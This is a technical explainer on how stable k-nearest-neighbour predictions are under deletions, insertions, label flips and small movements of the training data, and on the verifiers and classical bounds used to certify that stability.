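# Stability of k-nearest-neighbour predictions under small changes to the training data, and how to verify it

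## The k-nearest-neighbour classifier and what a stable prediction is

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) finds the k labelled examples closest to a new input and returns the most common label among them. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method, one of the oldest in machine learning, in 1951, and Thomas Cover later expanded it. Engineers still use it to recommend videos, categorise documents and detect anomalies.

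Each k-NN prediction depends on only a few stored examples, so a small change to the training data can reverse it. A person may withdraw a record, an annotator may have entered the wrong label, or an attacker may have planted false examples. A prediction is stable if it stays the same under every such change up to a given size. For k-NN, we can often either prove that a prediction is stable or find a change that shows it is not.

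### Distance, neighbours and votes

A training set T is a collection of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of numbers describing an example and y is its label. k-NN can in principle use any measure of distance between these lists. The most common is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The classifier computes the distance from a new input to every training example, keeps the k closest, and counts each one's label as one vote.

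Suppose the five messages stored in a mail filter that are closest to a new message have, from nearest to farthest, the labels spam, spam, legitimate, legitimate, legitimate. The filter returns "spam" by two votes to one with k = 3, but "legitimate" by three votes to two with k = 5.

Ties complicate this. Two training examples may be equally far from the input when only one of the k places is left. scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors*, a manual page for a popular Python library, warns that if the two have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Votes can also tie. An odd k prevents this with two labels, but with three labels and k = 5 the votes may split two, two and one.

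Implementations often break distance ties at random. This does little harm in everyday use, but it makes the effect of an edit hard to determine, because the label could differ between two runs on identical data. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, therefore fix the tie-breaking rules in advance. They suggest computing a hash for each training example (a number that a fixed formula derives from its features and label). When examples tie for a place among the k neighbours, the one that ranks higher by hash gets it. A fixed ranking of the labels settles tied votes. An example's hash does not depend on which other examples are in the set, so adding, removing or changing one example does not alter the hash order of the others.

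### Choosing k by cross-validation

As the mail filter example shows, the choice of k can matter a great deal. A larger k reduces the effect of noisy examples but blurs the boundaries between classes, and the best value depends heavily on the data. Choosing the k that makes the fewest errors on the training set is a mistake. With k = 1, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so the training error is zero (barring duplicates with conflicting labels) regardless of how well the classifier predicts new examples.

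The standard remedy is p-fold cross-validation, which tests each candidate k only on examples held back from the vote:

1. Divide the training set at random into p groups of roughly equal size, called folds.
2. For one candidate k, set one group aside, classify its members by k-NN using the other p − 1 groups, and record the share of errors.
3. Do the same for each of the other groups and average the p error rates.
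4. Repeat this for every candidate k and keep the one with the lowest average error.

scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide recommends five or ten folds as a general rule. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, used ten, and tried every k from 1 up to a tenth of the size of the training set. Tuning is by far the slowest part of k-NN. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, they put it at about 30 minutes, against less than a minute for a prediction.

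The random division into groups raises the same difficulty as random tie-breaking. When Li and colleagues delete examples, they keep every remaining example in its original group, so any change in the chosen k comes from the deletion and not from a new random division.

### The data are the model

Most learning methods turn the training data into a model such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. Once a program has built the tree, it no longer needs the examples. k-NN keeps the examples and uses them for each prediction. In scikit-learn's words, neighbour-based methods "simply 'remember'" their training data. If somebody deletes a stored message from the mail filter, the next prediction uses the edited store, with no retraining.

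An edit to the training data can change a prediction in two ways. It can change which examples vote, which Li and colleagues call direct influence. It can also change the value of k that cross-validation selects, which they call indirect influence. In the mail filter, editing an unrelated message could shift the best k from 3 to 5. The new message's label would then change from "spam" to "legitimate" even though its five nearest neighbours stayed the same.

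### The definition

Let L stand for the whole learning procedure, so that L(T) is the classifier that comes from training set T, and L(T)(x) is the label it gives to input x. Choose which kinds of change to allow and a change budget n, the largest number of training examples that may change. Let N_n(T) be the set of all training sets that can be reached from T by at most n allowed changes, including T itself. The prediction for x is stable if

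L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in N_n(T).

This form of the definition comes from Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*. They wrote it for decision trees and called the property robustness to poisoning, where poisoning means deliberately corrupting the training data. The definition is not specific to trees, and Li, Wang and Wang (2022) applied it to k-NN in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning*.

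In this definition, the input x stays fixed while the training data vary. This differs from test-time robustness, which concerns changes to the input with the training data fixed. The definition also applies to one prediction at a time. A single classifier will usually make some stable predictions and some unstable ones, so it makes little sense to call k-NN itself stable or unstable.

L must be deterministic, which is why the tie rules matter, and it must be the procedure in use. If an engineer sets k = 3 by hand, L is just the vote. If cross-validation picks k, L includes the tuning, so a change to the training data can also affect the prediction indirectly, by changing k. The prediction for the same input and training data can therefore be stable when k is fixed but unstable when it is tuned.

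Any training set that can be reached with at most two changes can also be reached with at most three, so a prediction that is stable for n = 3 is also stable for n = 2 and n = 1. If the training set contains more than one label, no prediction is stable for every n, because deleting every example with the winning label changes the prediction. It is therefore useful to find the largest n for which a prediction is stable.

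### Deletion, and why it covers bad insertions

Drews and colleagues worked mainly with deletions, for which the set of reachable training sets is

Δ_n(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}.

These are all the subsets of T that leave out at most n examples. If T has four examples, A, B, C and D, and the budget n is 1, they are T itself and the four subsets with three examples each.

A set built from deletions can model an attacker who adds examples because any attack has already happened by the time we observe the training set T. T consists of an unknown clean set plus at most n bad examples, so removing exactly the bad examples would give back the clean set. The clean set is therefore a member of Δ_n(T), although we don't know which one. If every member of Δ_n(T) yields the same label for x, so does the clean set, and the bad examples made no difference to this prediction. The guarantee holds only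 if there are at most n bad examples.

The same mathematics applies to future removals. Suppose all the records in T are genuine and up to n people may ask for theirs to be removed. The training sets that could result are again the members of Δ_n(T). They do not include the sets that would result if an attacker later added n examples to T, since that requires insertions.

### Four kinds of change

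A deletion removes an example from the training data. It can represent withdrawing a record, or undoing past contamination, such as false entries in data gathered by crowdsourcing or from online repositories. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) adds a more benign case, in which an organisation that collected too much data about men can ask whether its predictions depend on the surplus.

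An insertion adds an example with any features and any label. It models future contributions from an open crowd, as well as records that should be in the data but are not. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a survey that bypassed low-income neighbourhoods. They call the insertion model "missing data" and the deletion model "fake data". These names can confuse readers because they describe the defect in the observed data rather than the edit that accounts for it.

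A label flip changes a training example's label but leaves all the inputs and the size of the training set the same. Flips can come from annotators' mistakes or from biased human decisions, such as when a lender rejected applicants it should have accepted and those rejections were recorded as labels.

A replacement swaps a training example for an arbitrary one. This is the natural model of tampering by someone who can rewrite stored records. A label flip is a replacement that keeps the old features and changes only the label.

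Whether a prediction is stable can depend on which of these changes is allowed, so a claim of stability is incomplete unless it names the kind of change. In the mail filter example with k = 3, suppose the neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are spam, spam, legitimate, legitimate, legitimate. Deleting one of the spam messages brings another legitimate message into the nearest three, and the vote becomes two to one for "legitimate". Flipping the label of a spam message has the same result. A single insertion cannot change the prediction, because both spam messages remain among the three nearest wherever the new message is added. For n = 1, the prediction is therefore stable under insertion but unstable under deletion, label flips and replacement.

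Researchers also combine these kinds of change. Jia and colleagues use one budget for modified, added and removed examples together, and measure the distance between two training sets as max(|T|, |T′|) − |T ∩ T′|. If someone rewrites one example out of 100, both sets have 100 members and share 99, so the distance is 1. Deleting three examples and adding three others counts as three changes, not six. Meyer and colleagues give each kind of change its own budget and can restrict it to one group of people, for example by allowing missing records only for women in a personnel database. Such restrictions reduce the number of possible training sets, so a prediction that is unstable under arbitrary changes may be stable under the changes an analyst has reason to expect.

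Vartanian et al., in *Training-Time Attacks Against K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested insertion attacks on synthetic and real data and found k-NN vulnerable in practice.

### Stable does not mean correct

The definition compares predictions only with one another, not with the true label of x, so a stable prediction can be wrong. If an annotator labelled a cluster of fifty spam messages as legitimate, a new spam message in the middle of that cluster will be classified as legitimate, and removing two or three neighbours will not change that. Conversely, the mail filter's prediction from a 2–1 vote may well be correct even though one deletion overturns it.

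Stability can be checked without knowing an input's true label. A stable prediction may therefore be wrong, but the property can be used on new inputs, whose true labels are generally unknown. Li and colleagues consider this a significant advantage of the definition. They have in mind a user who suspects some of the training data but is confident that at most n examples are bad. This user keeps a prediction that is proved stable and discards one that a possible clean training set would have changed. When the true labels of a test set are available, one can also count the predictions that are both stable and correct, as Jia and colleagues do.

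### Why one cannot simply try every change

The definition suggests an obvious test. List every training set in Δ_n(T), run k-NN on each, tuning included, and compare the labels. The trouble is the length of the list. Leaving out T itself, the number of sets to try is

C(|T|, 1) + C(|T|, 2) + … + C(|T|, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m.

Digits, a small benchmark of handwritten numerals, has 1,617 training examples in the experiments of Li and colleagues. On this benchmark, trying every single deletion took 8,032 seconds, according to the slides of Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*. That is about five seconds for each training set. At the same pace, larger budgets would take the following times:

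| Change budget n | Training sets to try | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,617 | a little over 2 hours |
| 2 | 1,308,153 | about 75 days |
| 16 | about 9.8 × 10³⁷ | about 1.5 × 10³¹ years |

A budget of 16 is 1 per cent of this training set. In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues allowed enumeration two hours per test input. Even with n = 1, enumeration settled only one of 180 predictions, by finding a deletion that changed the predicted label, and ran out of time on the other 179.

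The number of possible datasets grows in the same way when labels can be flipped. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if up to 1 per cent of 1,000 women in a dataset may have received a wrong label, there are more than 10²³ possible datasets. With insertions or replacements, the number is infinite when features can take any real value, so no computer could list them all.

Listing every set is infeasible, but that does not mean the question is hard. Most of the 9.8 × 10³⁷ sets differ only in examples far from x. If k is fixed, deleting up to n examples can change the vote only through the k + n nearest neighbours, because at most n examples can move up to fill the gaps. Even among those neighbours, only the labels matter, since removing one spam message instead of another leaves the same count. Tuning k removes part of this simplification, because a distant example can still affect which k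 is chosen.

### Certifying, falsifying and failing to decide

A program that checks stability can return three answers. It certifies a prediction if it proves that no allowed change to the training set alters the label. This proof must cover every training set that the allowed changes can produce. It falsifies stability if it finds one allowed change that alters the label, which anyone can confirm by running k-NN on the changed training set. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

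A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unstable prediction, and complete if it decides every case. Enumeration over a finite list is both sound and complete given unlimited time, but only sound under a time limit. Soundness also depends on which procedure L the proof covers. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues holds for a fixed k. Li and colleagues call it unsound for k-NN as a whole because it does not cover changes to k through tuning. Both statements are true, but a user who tunes k needs a guarantee that covers those changes.

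Drews and colleagues gave up completeness for speed. Their program, Antidote, computes an over-approximation, with bounds wide enough to include every outcome that could occur and perhaps some that could not. If all outcomes within the bounds have the same label, so do all the real ones, and the certificate is therefore sound. Antidote proved in 90 seconds that a decision tree's classification of one image of a seven was stable for n = 192, which covers about 10⁴³² training sets.

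Such bounds can be too loose to certify a stable prediction, as the simplest rule that Drews and colleagues describe shows. Suppose six examples vote white, two vote black, and up to three may be missing. In the worst case, all three missing examples are white, and white still wins three to two. But the rule bounds the number of white examples and the total number separately. It divides white's smallest count, 3, by the largest total, 8, to get a lower bound of 0.375 on white's share. It divides 2 by the smallest total, 5, to get an upper bound of 0.4 on black's share. The ranges overlap, so the rule cannot certify the prediction, even though it is stable. White's lower bound is too low because it removes three white examples from the count but none from the total. Antidote uses a tighter rule at this step, but other steps lose precision in similar ways, and it cannot falsify the cases it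 fails to certify.

An "unknown" from such a program is therefore not evidence of instability. Finding out more requires a search for a change to the training data that overturns the prediction, which the 2023 program of Li and colleagues carries out when its quick proof fails. On Digits with n = 16, where enumeration would take about 10³¹ years, it certified 80 per cent of the test predictions as stable, showed 19 per cent to be unstable and left 1 per cent undecided, averaging 19 seconds per input.

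## Changing the training data versus changing the test input

Editing the stored examples or altering the input can disturb a k-NN prediction. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes an attacker who alters the input by slightly defacing a stop sign so that an autonomous vehicle classifies it as a yield sign. This attacker may know the whole training set but cannot change it.

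Test-time robustness is the property that rules out such an attack. Fix the training set T and choose a radius r. The prediction for x is test-time robust at radius r if

L(T)(x′) = L(T)(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

Wang and colleagues define the robustness radius as the distance from x to the closest input with a different label. Its counterpart for changes to the training data is the largest change budget n for which a prediction is stable.

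| | Stability under training changes | Test-time robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The training set T | The input x |
| What stays fixed | The input x | The training set T |
| Usual measure of the change | Number of examples | Distance |
| Who could cause it | Annotators, contributors, people who withdraw records, attackers who can write to the data store | Anyone who supplies or distorts an input, or a noisy sensor |
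| Other predictions at risk | Any that the classifier makes from then on | None |

Moving the input also cannot change k, so indirect influence arises only when the training data change.

The vocabulary in this field is misleading. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024), who built a verifier for k-NN, call a classifier "stable" on an input if its label stays the same throughout a region around that input, which is test-time robustness. They reserve "robust" for predictions that are also correct, which Wang and colleagues call "astute". A certificate of "stability" from the Fassina verifier does not mean that the prediction would stay the same if a training record were deleted.

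### Neither property implies the other

Two examples with a single feature and k = 1 show how much stability under changes to the training data can differ from stability under changes to the test input. In both, the test input is at 0 and the prediction is A.

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with one training point labelled A at 1.0 and one labelled B at 1.2 predicts A for any input below their midpoint, 1.1. A test input at 0 can therefore move almost 1.1 to the right, or any distance to the left, and still be classified as A. But deleting the A point changes the prediction to B.

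(b) The training set has 100 copies of A at −1 and 100 copies of B at 1.01. The midpoint is now 0.005, so moving the input just over 0.005 to the right changes the prediction to B. But deleting any 99 training points leaves the prediction unchanged, because at least one A remains at distance 1 and every B is farther away.

Deleting training examples tests how many of them support the winning label, while moving the input tests where the decision boundary lies. The number of deletions needed to overturn a prediction can change without the robustness radius changing, and vice versa. Replacing every training example with 100 copies multiplies the number of deletions needed by 100 but doesn't move the 1-NN decision boundary. Multiplying every feature by ten makes each robustness radius ten times as large but doesn't change the number of deletions needed, because the order of the neighbours stays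 the same.

As in the mail filter, the kind of training change also matters. Inserting a single B at 0 would change the prediction in example (b).

### When the stored examples move slightly

A third case falls between these two properties: the training data change, but only by small distances. This can happen when someone rounds the stored measurements, recalibrates an instrument or recomputes the features with new software. Every example may then move a little, whereas a change budget lets a few examples change completely.

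A simple condition guarantees that such movements do no harm. Sort the training examples by their distance from x, and write d(k) for the distance of the k-th and d(k+1) for that of the next one. Suppose that each example moves by at most r while x stays where it is. By the triangle inequality, no distance from x changes by more than r. The old neighbours are now at most d(k) + r away, and all other examples are at least d(k+1) − r away. The set of neighbours is therefore unchanged if d(k) + r < d(k+1) − r, that is, if

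2r < d(k+1) − d(k).

If the labels and k also stay the same, so does the prediction. The condition does not rule out indirect influence through k.

The same inequality holds when only the test input moves, since this also changes each distance by at most r. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) proves a version for learned distances whose feature weights vary across the input space. In that version, r must be multiplied by a constant that bounds how quickly the distances can change.

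If the input and the training examples all move by up to r, each distance can change by up to 2r, and the condition becomes 4r < d(k+1) − d(k). *Flow-Guided Target-Space Alignment via Path Consistency* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for a model that predicts where each data point belongs in a fixed space, so every point carries some error. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) proves it for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and shows that no number smaller than four would work in general.

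Sumiya also lets each point have its own limit on how far it can move. If the limits are r₀ for the input, r₁ for a current neighbour and r₂ for a non-neighbour, the gap between the two points' distances from the input can shrink by at most 2r₀ + r₁ + r₂. The input's limit counts twice because moving the input affects both distances. The bound gives the factor of two when only the input moves, or when only the training points move and their limits are equal. It gives the factor of four when all three limits are equal.

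These conditions guarantee that the set of neighbours stays the same, but a prediction can stay the same even when its neighbours change. In example (b), the nearest and second-nearest examples are both copies of A at distance 1, so the gap is zero and the condition guarantees nothing. For k = 1, Touza and Yuan and colleagues give versions that compare the distance to the nearest example of the winning label with the distance to the nearest example of any other label. In (b) this gap is 0.01, which guarantees that the prediction stays the same if the input moves by less than 0.005, exactly the distance to the boundary.

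The table shows how large a change has to be to overturn each prediction. The movements must be just over the distance given.

| What may change | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|
| The input moves | 1.1 | 0.005 |
| Every training example moves | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| The input and every training example move | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Examples disappear | 1 deletion | 100 deletions |

The limits in example (a) differ (1.1 versus 0.1) because training examples can move independently. If A moves right to 1.11 and B moves left to 1.09, B becomes the nearer of the two. Moving the input to the right brings it closer to both by the same amount, so A stays 0.2 closer until the input reaches A. The gap condition allows for the worst case, in which one distance grows while the other shrinks, so it guarantees stability only for movements below 0.1, whether the training examples or the input move. That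 is the exact limit for the training examples, but the actual limit for the input is eleven times larger.

In example (b), A and B lie on opposite sides of the input. Moving the input towards B also moves it away from A, so the worst case does occur. Sumiya uses this layout to show that the factor of four is necessary.

Shifting the input by some vector has the same effect on the distances as shifting every training example by the opposite vector. So, with k fixed, if a prediction stays the same however the training examples move independently, each by up to r, it is test-time robust at radius r. But a prediction that is test-time robust at radius r can still change when the training examples move independently by up to r, as example (a) shows for any r between 0.1 and 1.1.

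A prediction that survives many deletions can still change when a training point moves slightly. In example (b), moving a single B by just over 0.01, from 1.01 to slightly below 1, makes it the nearest neighbour.

The size of a guarantee also depends on how many neighbourhoods it covers. A guarantee for one prediction depends only on the gap at that input, but a joint guarantee is limited by the smallest gap among all the inputs. Sumiya applied the condition to 585 particles in a simulated fluid at three moments, with k = 5. The smallest of the 1,755 gaps limited the joint guarantee to movements of about one millionth of a unit in standardised coordinates.

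### Verifying test-time robustness with intervals

The gap condition uses only the original distances, but a verifier can do better by working out how each distance changes as the input moves. Fassina and colleagues do this with abstract interpretation, which runs a computation on a description of a whole set of values instead of on one value at a time. Their program, NAVe, computes a set that includes every label k-NN could return in a region around the input, and possibly some it could not.

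The simplest way to describe a set of possible values is with an interval, which records a lower and an upper bound. Arithmetic on intervals produces an interval that contains every possible result. For example, if u lies in [1, 3], then u − 8 lies in [−7, −5] and |u − 8| lies in [5, 7].

Consider an example from Fassina and colleagues in which the input is (2, 4) and each feature may change by up to 1. They measure Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between features. Three training examples matter: red at (1, 5), red at (8, 4) and green at (9, 4). NAVe proceeds as follows:

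1. Describe the region by one interval per feature, here [1, 3] and [3, 5].
2. Compute an interval for the distance from the region to each training example. The results are [0, 4] for the first red example, [5, 8] for the second and [6, 9] for the green one.
3. Sort the examples by the lower ends of these intervals and take the first k. An example gives its label a certain vote if every remaining example with a different label is definitely farther away. Otherwise its vote is only possible. Examples further down the list also add possible votes if their intervals overlap with those of the first k.
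4. Tighten the vote counts using the fact that they must add up to k. If k = 7 and two labels have between 2 and 4 votes and between 1 and 3 votes, the counts can only be 4 and 3.
5. Return every label that could still win. If there is only one, the prediction is certified.

With k = 1, the first red example is certainly the nearest, so NAVe certifies "red". With k = 3, all three examples vote, and red wins two to one. With k = 2, the intervals [5, 8] and [6, 9] overlap, so the program cannot determine which example is second nearest and returns both labels. In fact, the second red example is closer than the green one throughout the region. The interval for each distance is exact, but the program compares the intervals without accounting for both distances depending on the same input.

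Example (a) has the same problem. If the input can move by r, the intervals for the two distances are [1 − r, 1 + r] and [1.2 − r, 1.2 + r], for r up to 1. They are separate only when r is below 0.1, so comparing intervals certifies no more here than the gap condition does.

### Zonotopes keep track of the shared input

A zonotope describes a quantity as a central value plus multiples of "noise symbols", each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Two quantities that depend on the same unknown can share a symbol. In example (a) with r = 0.5, the input is 0.5e, where e is a noise symbol. Its distance from A is 1.0 − 0.5e and its distance from B is 1.2 − 0.5e. Subtracting the distance from A from the distance from B cancels e and leaves 0.2, so A is always nearer and the prediction is certified.

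Addition and multiplication by a constant are exact on zonotopes, but absolute values and squares generally are not. NAVe approximates them and adds a new noise symbol for the error, which can make zonotopes less precise than intervals. Fassina and colleagues give an example with the region [0, 2] and two training points with different labels, one at 0 and the other at 4.1. The intervals for the squared distances are [0, 4] and [4.41, 16.81], which do not overlap, so intervals certify the prediction. The zonotope calculation uses two separate symbols for the same square, e², and fails to certify the prediction.

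Sharing symbols also limits what a certificate covers. Fassina and colleagues argue that a certificate for changes to the input also holds when every training example may move by the same amount per feature. This is correct for intervals because the distance from a moved input to a fixed example has the same interval as the distance from the fixed input to a moved example, and the program treats each interval separately.

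For zonotopes, the argument holds only if all the training examples move together. Each distance has the same range in both cases, but comparing two distances relies on a shared symbol, and independent movements do not share one. In example (a), zonotopes certify the prediction for an input that moves by 0.5. If the training examples move by 0.5 instead, A can go to 1.5 and B to 0.7, and the prediction becomes B. A correct analysis needs separate symbols for each training example.

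### How many predictions NAVe certified

Fassina and colleagues tested NAVe on seven standard classification datasets, with k set to 1, 3, 5 and 7 and with Manhattan and Euclidean distance. They scaled every numerical feature to between 0 and 1 and let all the numerical features change at once, by between 0.1 and 10 per cent of that range (at most 5 per cent for the Letter dataset).

Using zonotopes, NAVe certified more than 80 per cent of test predictions for every k and both distances, up to a limit that depended on the dataset. The limit was 10 per cent for Australian (credit applications), 5 per cent for BreastCancer, 3 per cent for Fourclass and Pendigits (handwritten digits), and 0.5 per cent for Diabetes, Letter and Satimage (satellite images). Because NAVe is sound but not complete, the certified shares are lower bounds on the shares of predictions that are stable.

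Many of the certified predictions were wrong. On Diabetes, where k-NN is right about 70 per cent of the time, intervals with Euclidean distance certified over 80 per cent of predictions for changes of up to 0.5 per cent, but only around 60 per cent of all predictions were both certified and correct.

The same program can check whether a prediction depends on a person's race or gender, by letting that attribute take any value. When nothing else varies, NAVe tries each value separately and its answer is exact. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, an average of 64.7 per cent of predictions stayed the same whatever the person's race. On German, a credit dataset, 83.8 per cent stayed the same whatever the person's gender. Both tests changed only the person's own record and kept the training data fixed. Biased labels in the training data are a separate problem, but a verifier can allow for biased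 labels and changes to the record at once.

The slowest case, Compas with zonotopes and Euclidean distance, took about four minutes per input on a small cloud machine with one processor. Fassina and colleagues' framework, which they believed was the first for certifying the robustness of k-NN, came after *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019). That paper introduced a method that computes a lower bound on the smallest input change that alters the label, in a time that does not depend on k.

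### How k affects robustness and the cost of checking it

Wang and colleagues proved in 2018 that if k stays constant as the training set grows, the test-time robustness radius shrinks towards zero wherever the labels are noisy, meaning that an input there could have either label. This happens because, with enough data, some group of k examples with the opposite label will lie very close to any such input. The proof assumes that the data have a smooth enough distribution.

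Accuracy can still be high. If one label in ten is wrong in every region, the accuracy of 1-NN approaches 82 per cent as the training set grows, while its robustness radius approaches zero.

They also proved that the problem disappears if k grows at a rate of √(dn log n), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of features. k-NN then becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible rule for someone who knows the true probabilities. But this k is too large to be practical. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, the formula gives about 22,700 neighbours before any constant factor. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed keeping k = 1 and protecting predictions against changes to the input by removing training examples until those with opposite labels are well separated.

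Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied how hard it is to find the robustness radius exactly. They wanted to explain predictions, and the smallest change to an input that alters its label shows which features mattered. In one of their examples, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a 4 made a 1-NN classifier label it as a 9.

The difficulty depends on the measure of distance. Under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two training examples form a flat surface. The inputs that receive a given label therefore fill regions with flat sides, and standard optimisation methods can find the point in each region closest to x. For a fixed k, the running time is polynomial in the size of the data, but the exponent grows with k. The number of regions is at most the size of the training set raised to the power 2k, which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷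 for MNIST with k = 5. Barceló and colleagues showed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Under Manhattan distance, deciding whether a label-changing input exists within a given distance is NP-complete, even for k = 1 with two training examples, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In the proof, each feature corresponds to an item in a knapsack problem. Changing a feature uses some of the allowed distance and brings the input closer to switching labels, and both amounts depend on the feature. The problem is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features when the distance is the number of features that differ.

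These are worst-case results. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to compute explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

Deletions are much easier to analyse when k is fixed. With two training examples, there are only three non-empty training sets to try, however many features each example has. For larger sets, only the labels of the nearest examples matter, so a program can count votes to check whether deletions could change the prediction.

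## How often leaving out one training example changes a prediction

Counting votes can show whether any deletion changes a prediction, but the number of deletions that do so matters too. Example (b) had 100 copies of A at −1, 100 copies of B at 1.01 and an input at 0, with k = 1. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to delete 100 of these 200 examples, and only one, removing every A, changes the prediction to B. The prediction is therefore unstable for n = 100 if an attacker picks the examples, but deleting 100 at random will almost certainly not change it.

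Average stability measures how often a random change matters. The usual version leaves out one example at a time. Write n_T for the number of training examples and T∖i for the training set without the i-th one. The leave-one-out instability of the prediction for x is the fraction of the n_T single deletions for which

L(T∖i)(x) ≠ L(T)(x).

If this fraction is zero, the prediction is stable under deletion for n = 1. If it is 0.001 and T has 10,000 examples, deleting any one of ten particular examples changes the prediction, so the prediction has no worst-case guarantee even for n = 1.

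Statisticians usually average over inputs and training sets as well. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning method as having hypothesis stability β if deleting one training example changes the loss on a random new input by at most β on average. For a classifier, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With two labels, the loss changes exactly when the predicted label does, so β bounds the probability of a label change. With three or more labels, a switch from one wrong label to another leaves the loss at 1, so hypothesis stability does not measure it.

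Bousquet and Elisseeff also define uniform stability, which takes the worst case over all training sets, deletions and inputs. For a method that outputs only labels, this value is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the method returns the same classifier regardless of the data. A worst-case guarantee for k-NN must therefore apply to a particular training set and input.

### At most k deletions can matter

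Suppose that k is fixed and that a deletion doesn't alter the distances or the tie-breaking order of the other examples. If the deleted example is not among the k nearest to x, the same k examples vote as before and the label stays the same. At most k of the n_T single deletions can therefore change the label, so the leave-one-out instability is at most

k / n_T.

For MNIST with k = 5, the bound is 5 in 60,000 deletions, or 1 in 12,000. It holds for every new input, regardless of how the data arose.

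Many of these k deletions also leave the prediction unchanged. With two labels and an odd k, a deletion can change the prediction only if the winning label leads by one vote and the (k + 1)th nearest example has the other label. When both conditions hold, the prediction changes if the deleted example is one of the (k + 1)/2 neighbours with the winning label, and not otherwise. In the mail filter with k = 3, spam wins by two votes to one and the fourth nearest message is legitimate, so exactly two deletions change the prediction. The bound for two labels therefore improves to (k + 1)/(2n_T).

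Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner proved a different bound in 1979. As Bousquet and Elisseeff state it, the hypothesis stability of k-NN satisfies

β ≤ (4/n_T) √(k/2π),

which is about 1.6√k/n_T. This is smaller than k/n_T from k = 3 onwards, and smaller than (k + 1)/(2n_T) for odd k from 9 onwards. But it applies only to the average over random training sets and inputs. With k = 25 it allows about 8 label-changing deletions on average, while an individual prediction can have 13.

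### What the classical bounds were for

The early work on average stability was about estimating test error. A natural estimate is the leave-one-out error, which is the share of training examples that a method misclassifies when it predicts each one from all the others. It was hard to show that this is close to the error on new inputs. A common approach bounds the gap using the VC dimension, a measure of how varied a method's possible classifiers are, but these bounds are useless for k-NN because its VC dimension is infinite.

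Deleting one training example rarely changes a k-NN prediction, because each prediction depends on only a few examples. In 1978, Rogers and Wagner used this to bound the gap between the leave-one-out error and the true error. Devroye and Wagner extended the result to other rules that use only the k nearest examples.

In the version that Bousquet and Elisseeff prove, the true error exceeds the leave-one-out error by at most

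√((1 + 6n_Tβ) / (2n_Tδ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take 10,000 training examples, k = 5 and a probability of 95 per cent. With Devroye and Wagner's value for β, the gap is at most 15 percentage points. With a million examples it is at most 1.5 points. These are loose guarantees, and they get looser as k grows: for k = 101 and 10,000 examples, the gap could be 31 points. Devroye and Wagner also proved bounds that loosen much more slowly as the required probability rises and that do not depend on k.

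Later work made it practical to leave out many examples at once. Leave-p-out cross-validation averages the error over every way of holding back p examples, which usually takes far too long. Celisse and Mary-Huard (2015), in *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor*, describe a formula that gives the exact average for k-NN in time proportional to p × n_T. If a training example is held back with p − 1 others, its k-th nearest remaining neighbour originally ranked between k and k + p − 1 by distance. For each possible rank, the other k − 1 voters are a random selection from the nearer examples, so a standard formula gives the probability of each vote count.

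The same counting gives the exact share of all deletions of n examples that would change a given prediction. It also makes it unnecessary to divide the data randomly into folds.

### Why larger k can look both better and worse

All the bounds on β grow with k. Bousquet and Elisseeff call this somewhat counter-intuitive, because a vote among many neighbours seems more robust to noise than a vote among few. With a larger k, more deletions change which neighbours vote. But a deletion changes the label only when the vote is close, and a larger k can make close votes rarer.

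Suppose there are two labels and that each example near x independently has label A with the same probability. The table shows the expected number of single deletions that change the prediction. Dividing this number by n_T gives the leave-one-out instability.

| k | Most that can matter | Nearby labels split 50–50 | Split 60–40 | Split 80–20 | Split varies evenly from 0–100 to 100–0 across inputs |
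|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 13 | 2.01 | 1.19 | 0.006 | 0.48 |
| 101 | 51 | 4.02 | 0.50 | under 10⁻⁹ | 0.50 |

Increasing k makes predictions more stable where one label has a clear local majority. With an 80–20 split, a one-vote lead among 25 neighbours is so unlikely that leaving out one example almost never changes the prediction. With a 60–40 split, it takes many more neighbours to get this benefit. Where the labels are pure noise, changes become more common as k grows. The expected number of training examples whose removal changes the prediction approaches √(k/2π), which is a quarter of Devroye and Wagner's bound, so the √k growth in their bound does occur.

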